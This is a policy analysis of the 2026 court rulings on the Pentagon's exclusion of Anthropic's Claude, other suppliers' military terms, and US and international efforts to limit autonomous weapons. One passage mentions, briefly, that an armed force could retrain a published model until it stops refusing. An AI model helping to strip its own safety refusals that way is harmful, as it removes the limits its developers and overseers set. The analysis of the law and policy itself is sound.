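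The D.C. Circuit applied a broader definition. Writing for the majority, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped government users from completing a task, and that the Pentagon could not be sure the model would work when needed. The definition, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic cannot reach a model once it has been delivered, but this did not help its case much, because the military cannot rely on models that are never updated and Anthropic trains each new version.

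The two results are compatible because the courts ruled on separate designations with different definitions. Bot Mutiny quotes the D.C. Circuit as having "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. Anthropic won one case and lost the other, and the surviving designation is enough to keep Claude out of Pentagon systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon.

The courts disagreed about the government's motives, though both accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public statements on AI safety. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority cited the timing, since the company had campaigned for safety limits for years and the Pentagon had still given it a contract.

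Judge Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same events. The contract limits had been in place for two years without trouble, and the threats began only after the dispute reached the press. Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. It is therefore hard to believe that public criticism played no part, but the timing also makes it hard to believe that the Pentagon would have excluded a company that had signed.

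### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed with the D.C. Circuit majority about the 2018 Act, arguing that Anthropic did not fall within its definition of a supply-chain risk. She concluded that the Act did not authorise the exclusion, so she did not need to decide the free-speech claim. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary incorrectly says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

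In the argument that Bot Mutiny quotes, she interpreted "manipulate" in light of the terms that precede it in the Act, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore read it as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

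The majority's reading could apply widely. Suppliers of general-purpose models commonly train them to refuse some requests, such as help with biological weapons, and such a refusal also denies the user a function. The secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. The second condition is not very demanding as the majority applied it, because they accepted a "clean break" in place of a detailed inquiry into each contractor's use of Claude. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of their position.

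On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary where Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat. The court had not answered the petition by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing might not change the result.

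Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons are lawful or whether Claude is reliable enough to control one. The majority left the president and the secretary to weigh the risks of using a new technology against the risks of going without it. A legal adviser therefore cannot cite either ruling as evidence that a particular weapon satisfies the law of war.

### What the other suppliers accepted

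Anthropic was the only large American supplier to refuse the "all lawful use" standard. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) contrasts this refusal with the position of other model-makers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

OpenAI says that agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars OpenAI's models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This seems close to Anthropic's limit, but the two could have different results for the same weapon. If senior officials approved the launcher drone under Directive 3000.09, Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare would probably still rule out using Claude on it. OpenAI's clause might not rule out using its models, because the directive does not require a person to approve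 each target.

A clause that refers to Pentagon policy can also weaken when the policy changes. A new version of the directive has been ordered, so a supplier in OpenAI's position needs to know whether its contract refers to the current text or its replacement.

OpenAI also said that it would run its models from the cloud and keep its own safety software in place. Cloud deployment makes it hard to use a model on a drone with no radio link, and unlike a promise, it does not depend on the buyer's good faith. It does much less to stop a headquarters from passing the model's choice of targets to a weapon. In an internal message that leaked to the press, Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater". His claim needs independent evidence because he was describing a competitor that had just taken over his customer.

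Less is public about the terms that Google and xAI accepted. If they agreed to all lawful uses without adding terms about weapons, the only limits on how their models are used are those set by the law and the Pentagon. A procurement official can read the clauses, which may differ even between suppliers that accepted the same standard.

### Whether company limits are a sound safeguard

The first argument against relying on companies is that their executives are not accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a secretary and cut a budget, but nobody elected Amodei. If a handful of executives could decide which lawful operations an armed force may carry out, they would be making defence policy for people who cannot replace them. An executive could also refuse for a bad reason, such as protecting sales in another country.

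How far this objection applies to Anthropic depends on when it set its limits. A company that says before signing what its product is unfit for leaves the buyer free to go elsewhere, much as a lorry maker does by stating a maximum load. A company that adds a limit once troops depend on the product has something much closer to a veto. Anthropic's two limits were in its terms from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Even so, the Pentagon was still moving off Claude more than six months after the president's order, so in practice it was not completely free to leave.

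Elected control also has a weakness here, because voters and most members of Congress cannot see how the military uses a model on a classified network. The dispute over Anthropic's terms revealed more about the military's plans than the Pentagon had volunteered, including that it wanted no contractual limit on lawful autonomous weapons. A supplier's refusal can therefore help voters hold a government to account, even though the supplier does not answer to them.

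More practically, the buyer can replace the supplier. Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of autonomous weapons but did not stop the Pentagon from building them with another model. Suppose five companies could do the job and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. The true chance is probably lower, because each refusal makes the contract more valuable to the remaining companies. The replacement may also be less reliable than the model the careful supplier withheld.

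Punishing companies that refuse makes refusal even rarer. Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment. A supplier with weaker finances, or with shareholders who care less about autonomous weapons, would find it much easier to sign.

Companies also change their policies without pressure from a court. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons and dropped the promise in 2025, and OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses in 2024. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations, and another change of policy could remove the two that are left. Voters had no say in these decisions. A company that publishes its model has even less control, because an armed force can download a copy and retrain it until it stops refusing.

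Company limits still have some value as a stopgap. The supplier may know about a fault that nobody else has found, and a refusal forces the buyer to look for a substitute, which takes time and may lead it to reconsider the plan. But an assessor should treat such a limit as a warning about one product and only weak evidence of whether the armed force will field the weapon.

### Writing a limit that both sides can check

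Much of the quarrel came from terms that neither side could verify. It is unclear whether a ban on "lethal autonomous warfare" covers a ship's missile-defence gun or a drone that may strike only unmanned launchers. A clearer clause would describe the prohibited function. For example, it might state that no output of the model may release a weapon unless a person has approved that target after seeing evidence that did not come from the model.

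If the supplier limits the model's use because of concerns about reliability, the contract can state what evidence would lift the limit. For the launcher drone, it might require 3,000 trials with civilian lorries and no false detections, in the season and terrain in which the army plans to fight. The trials would be repeated for each new version. The army would then know what it had to show, and the supplier could not keep changing the requirement. If the supplier's objection is moral, it should say so before the buyer builds anything around the model.

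The supplier can't inspect a classified network, so someone else has to. An inspector with the right clearance could read the logs and report each year whether anyone had broken the terms, without telling the company about particular operations. The supplier would have to disclose all refusals it had deliberately trained into the model. This would let the buyer test for them and partly address the fear of hidden guardrails.

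The contract needs a separate clause to address the Pentagon's worry that a supplier could veto an operation. The supplier could give up any right to interrupt operations and agree that its only remedy for a breach is to stop supplying new versions, after a handover of perhaps six months. A commander would then never have to call the company for permission. But a breach could continue for months, so a supplier that expected the model to kill civilians in that time would have good reason not to sign.

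Pentagon negotiators could agree now to the inspector, the disclosures and the handover, but Hegseth's January order does not let them accept the limit if it forbids something lawful.

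## Fixing limits in national law and treaty

Hegseth's January order rests on his own authority, so Congress could overrule it by passing a law. But an American law would not restrain Russian or Chinese forces, which is why many governments want a treaty. Orders, laws and treaties differ in whom they bind, who can change them and how anyone would discover a breach.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Who can change it | How a breach might come to light |
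|---|---|---|---|
| Military directive | One country's armed forces | The defence minister or a deputy | Internal inspectors or leaks |
| Statute | That country's government | The legislature | Reports to legislators, audits and occasionally lawsuits |
| Political declaration | Nobody legally | Any government that endorsed it, at any time | Journalists and other states' intelligence services |
| Treaty | The states that join | Its members together, though each can usually leave | Inspections, if the treaty provides for them |

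If officials can change a rule easily, they can update it for new models but also weaken it. The Pentagon could add a test for language models to Directive 3000.09 within weeks and drop it just as quickly. After President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive in June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth arguing that the changes would put civilians at greater risk, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Gallego could not stop the rewrite alone, though he could demand an explanation.

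### What Congress has enacted

Congress sets much of its policy for the Pentagon in a yearly defence authorisation act. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe how recent acts oblige the Pentagon to keep the congressional defence committees informed about autonomous weapons:

- The act for fiscal 2024 requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09.
- The act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
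- The act for fiscal 2026 requires written notice within 30 days whenever the Pentagon waives the directive, with the reason, the weapon and the expected duration.

These duties help legislators learn what the Pentagon has done, but none requires a person to approve a strike. The waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex. The notice can also arrive a month after the waiver, when troops may already have used the weapon.

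Section 1533 of the 2026 act, which covers AI models more generally, requires a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing them by June 2027 and to assess the major systems by January 2028. Trump's June memorandum gave Hegseth 120 days, until early October 2026, to change procurement so that the newest models could enter service quickly. The Pentagon could therefore adopt several generations of models before it has to finish assessing the first.

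Congress also left the performance standards to the Pentagon. The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year and excludes research systems not yet in operational use. Maven easily qualifies. But Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users, so a model that a few specialists use to plan strikes might not qualify.

### What Congress proposed in 2026

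The dispute with Anthropic prompted several bills on human control. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced one on 8 June. Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026) describes it as a response to the Pentagon's attempts to blacklist companies that insisted on safeguards. The bill would require human oversight and a manual override "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold", according to Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026).

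That condition would turn the claim that autonomous weapons are premature into a legal rule. Its effect would depend on who set the threshold and for which task. If the Pentagon set the threshold, it could end the requirement by choosing a low one.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2027. The draft would write the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, so the Pentagon could no longer remove it alone. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would also require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, that the system record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, and that the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses.

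The records would help most after a strike such as the one on the school in Minab, when investigators need to know why a building was listed as a target. But the committee assigned the task of checking that weapons work in realistic conditions to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon had proposed cutting by two-thirds. The draft regulates autonomous weapons but also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

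According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would also essentially ban the use of AI to launch nuclear weapons. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a separate bill that would ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. The draft does not include that ban, so a model could still draw up a list of targets for a president.

The House committee's weaker version told the Pentagon to update its directive and consider many of the same issues, but let the Pentagon decide most of the details. In July a Republican, Tom Barrett, joined two Democrats in proposing a stricter rule. *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, describes the rule as covering any "intentionally lethal strike". Depending on how lawyers interpreted those words,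 the rule might not cover a drone that killed a family while attacking what it had classified as an empty launcher.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the combined text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which negotiators based on the committee's bill and the one the House passed in July. It includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and standards for autonomous defences against small drones. Negotiators often soften or drop provisions that came from only one chamber, so before relying on the Senate's rules on human judgement, a legal adviser should check the final text for them and confirm that the bill has become law.

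Even a strong statute would need someone to enforce it. American courts seldom rule on how the armed forces conduct a war, so legislators would have to rely mainly on hearings and control of the budget. They would also need to keep asking whether the Pentagon had complied. The 2026 act, for example, required the Pentagon to establish a committee on advanced AI by 1 April, but Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so.

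### Political declarations

Governments can agree on a declaration faster than a treaty because it creates no legal duties. In 2023 the United States launched a declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though not Russia or China. The endorsing states promised to test military AI, train the people who use it and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

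Governments can also easily abandon declarations. The United States and China both backed a call for responsible military AI at a 2023 summit in The Hague. At a later summit in the same series, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a statement of principles, but the United States and China did not.

Such promises can still be useful. A legislator can quote the 2023 declaration when asking why the Pentagon has not tested a model, and allies can use it to agree on common training. But the only penalty for a government that breaks one is criticism, if anyone finds out.

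### Geneva before November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Weapons Convention, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for particular weapons, such as a 1995 ban on lasers designed to blind. In 2019 the parties endorsed 11 guiding principles on autonomous weapons, but at their 2021 review conference they failed to agree to start treaty negotiations.

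In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons told a group of experts to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The report recommended that the November conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next, which left open whether there would be a treaty.

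Governments were far apart at the preparatory meeting a week later. Austria wanted the elements to become the basis for negotiations and warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the remaining disputes. Switzerland wanted a binding instrument but would accept one that also included political commitments. India preferred to continue deliberating and did not want to stigmatise the technology. China asked for a mandate that all sides could accept. Panama doubted that repeating the same discussions was worth the cost and proposed that any similar mandate allow at most five days of meetings.

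Governments can vote outside Geneva, and in autumn 2026, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The figure does not include how many states voted against it or abstained. It also overstates support for a treaty, because the campaign counted only 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, and Jurist describes those 98 as "supporting or open to negotiating" one.

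### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

At the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank during the week.

| Stage | Proposed task | What the change gave up |
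|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly specifying existing law | A clear aim of making new rules |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The promise of a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding elements |
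| By 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and parts of this account come from what delegates said in the corridors, but other reports confirm the outcome. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The parties will decide its legal form after the experts draft it.

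The consensus rule favours whoever is content with the existing law. If the talks had failed, Russia would have kept the legal position it wanted, while the treaty's supporters would have lost even the mandate to continue. The supporters therefore had more reason to give way as the deadline passed. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind, which made it pointless to offer better arguments.

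Russia and the United States also had a reason not to let the conference collapse, because supporters might then have taken the issue to a forum where neither country had a veto. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. A mandate lasting until 2028 makes it easier to argue that other governments should wait.

The result is a modest advance on paper. The experts previously had to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they have to produce the instrument itself. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the compromise a "significant step forward". But any party can block the text during drafting and can later block its adoption as a binding protocol.

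### Why the United States and Russia oppose a treaty

The United States prefers voluntary norms. Its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the experts needed more time to work out how existing law applies to these weapons and when a modified weapon needs a new review. The delegate suggested a mandate of several years, smaller groups for legal and technical questions, and voluntary exchanges between states about how they follow the law.

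France's statement lends this argument some support. France could accept a mandate to negotiate, but it said experts still had to settle matters including reviews of modified weapons, testing, and changes to a weapon's mission settings. Governments that want a treaty can answer that such details are usually settled during negotiations. The open questions are a reason to take time over the text, but not a strong reason to rule out binding rules in advance.

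Russia makes the more basic objection that there is no convincing case for any new restriction. It also told the expert group in a 2024 working paper that humanitarian concerns must be balanced against states' defence interests. Russia is fighting a war in which drones that can find targets without a pilot are more useful because of jamming. The Associated Press reports that campaigners suspect Russia and the United States mainly want more freedom to develop such weapons. That suspicion is reasonable, but a government can make a sound argument for selfish reasons, so the claim that existing law is enough has to be judged on its merits.

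### Three routes still open

Supporters of limits can keep negotiating in Geneva, write a treaty elsewhere, or use the rules on what governments buy and what companies may export. They can do more than one of these.

The main advantage of the Geneva talks is that their members include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Any text those countries accepted would cover most of the leading users of the technology. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets states propose new protocols, but the parties would probably still expect to adopt one by consensus. Unless the United States or Russia changes its policy, the most likely result in 2028 is another weak text or no text at all.

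A treaty negotiated outside the Weapons Convention could be stronger. When the Convention produced only partial limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to write their own ban, and they finished it the next year. Other governments did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty. The General Assembly can also start negotiations by vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

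The landmine treaty still changed how armies behave. Its members destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, and even some states outside the treaty came to find the weapon embarrassing. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left because they fear a Russian attack. The same fear would weaken a treaty on autonomous weapons, especially if Russia stayed out and its neighbours thought they needed the weapons to stop an invasion.

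Even some supporters of negotiations dislike holding them outside the convention. South Africa wanted a mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks, and South Korea wanted all the major powers to take part. A treaty without those powers would do little to restrain the armed forces that use commercial models most. It could still bind smaller armies before they buy autonomous weapons, and bar members from helping allies use them.

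Procurement rules can take effect fastest because a buyer can adopt them without anyone else's agreement. A group of allies could refuse any targeting model that lacked test results for the terrain where they expect to fight, and a supplier that wanted their business would have to run the tests. But the rules would bind only those buyers, and a government that valued speed could waive them.

Export controls can limit what foreign armies obtain, but they work better for hardware than for models. Customs officers can stop a shipment of drones or specialised chips, but a company can send a model abroad over the internet, and anyone can download a published model. The controls could slow an army that needs a supplier's help to install and update a model, but they would not stop one with capable engineers and a published model.

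### What each instrument would cover

Most proposals on autonomous weapons would not cover software like Maven because a person orders the strike, though a few of the American bills go further.

| Instrument | Decision-support systems | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Not unless the software is part of a weapon system | Only in a weapon system |
| Section 1533 of the 2026 act | Yes, if they count as major systems | Yes, on the same condition |
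| Coons-Reed and Kelly bills | Yes | Yes |
| Schiff and Beyer bills | Mostly not | Only in a weapon |
| 2023 political declaration | Yes | Yes, when armed forces use them |
| Instrument from Geneva | Probably not, unless the software works together with an autonomous weapon | Only in such a weapon |
| Procurement rules | If the buyer wants them to | If the buyer wants them to |

The bills use different wording to define which systems they cover. As introduced in the U.S. Senate (2026), the Coons-Reed bill covers any "artificial intelligence capability" the Pentagon uses. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) covers AI that the Pentagon has "developed, acquired, or operated", which would include a model it buys. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* deals with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Representative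 Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* deals with autonomous and AI-enabled weapons.

If a law used a broad definition and required the same human checks for a model that translates weather reports as for one that ranks targets, staff would waste time checking the first and might treat checks on the second as another formality. The Coons-Reed bill partly avoids this by making the Pentagon sort its systems according to how much human judgement each needs to limit the danger to civilians and troops. Congress can also legislate about particular products, as it did in the 2026 act, which bans the Pentagon from using certain foreign AI, including models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

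### Checking software that inspectors cannot see

Any limit on autonomy is hard to verify because the same drone can be legal or illegal depending on its software. An inspector may find at ten o'clock that the brigade's launcher drone attacks only after an operator approves. By noon a soldier could have loaded software that lets it attack without approval, and the drone would look the same.

Inspectors have no test for AI models equivalent to the neutron measurements used to tell Russian missiles apart. Researchers are trying to use a model's internal numbers to work out how it reaches an answer, but Fujimoto and Benz say these methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept. Even a perfect method would require access to the model, which an army would hesitate to grant because a rival who studied the recognition software could design better decoys.

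Fujimoto and Benz also point out that private companies lead the development of AI and that the technology can change while diplomats are still negotiating. They conclude that it may be too early for formal arms control. For now, they favour confidence-building measures, in which states reduce suspicion by sharing information instead of accepting limits. The voluntary exchanges that the United States proposed in Geneva would be one such measure. These exchanges could show how a rival says it reviews its weapons, but they could not verify that account.

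The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that inspectors check how states have used their weapons. For every strike, the armed force would keep a file of what the operator saw and the order the operator gave. It would compute a short code from the file and deposit it with an international body. The code would not reveal the file's contents, but changing the file afterwards would produce a different code. If somebody later questioned a strike, inspectors could ask for the file and check whether it matched the code.

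Random checks could make cheating risky. Suppose an army carried out 1,000 strikes, 20 of them without a person's approval. If inspectors asked for 100 files at random, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. The army could try to fake those 20 files before depositing the codes, or leave the strikes out. Inspectors would then need other evidence, such as satellite pictures of a strike with no file or a computer recovered from a crashed drone. The scheme cannot prevent an army from keeping autonomous software ready and loading it on the first day of a war.

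States sometimes accept bans without inspections. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and armies have not adopted such lasers as a normal weapon. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons also had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining it. An army that expects heavy jamming would gain much by secretly switching its drones to autonomous attack, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would be safer with some means of checking compliance.

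A country could start keeping the records needed for inspections before any treaty exists. The Senate committee's draft would require American systems to store the data and logic behind their choice of targets. If Congress also required a record of who approved each strike and what that person saw, the Pentagon would already have most of the records Gubrud and Altmann's inspectors would need.
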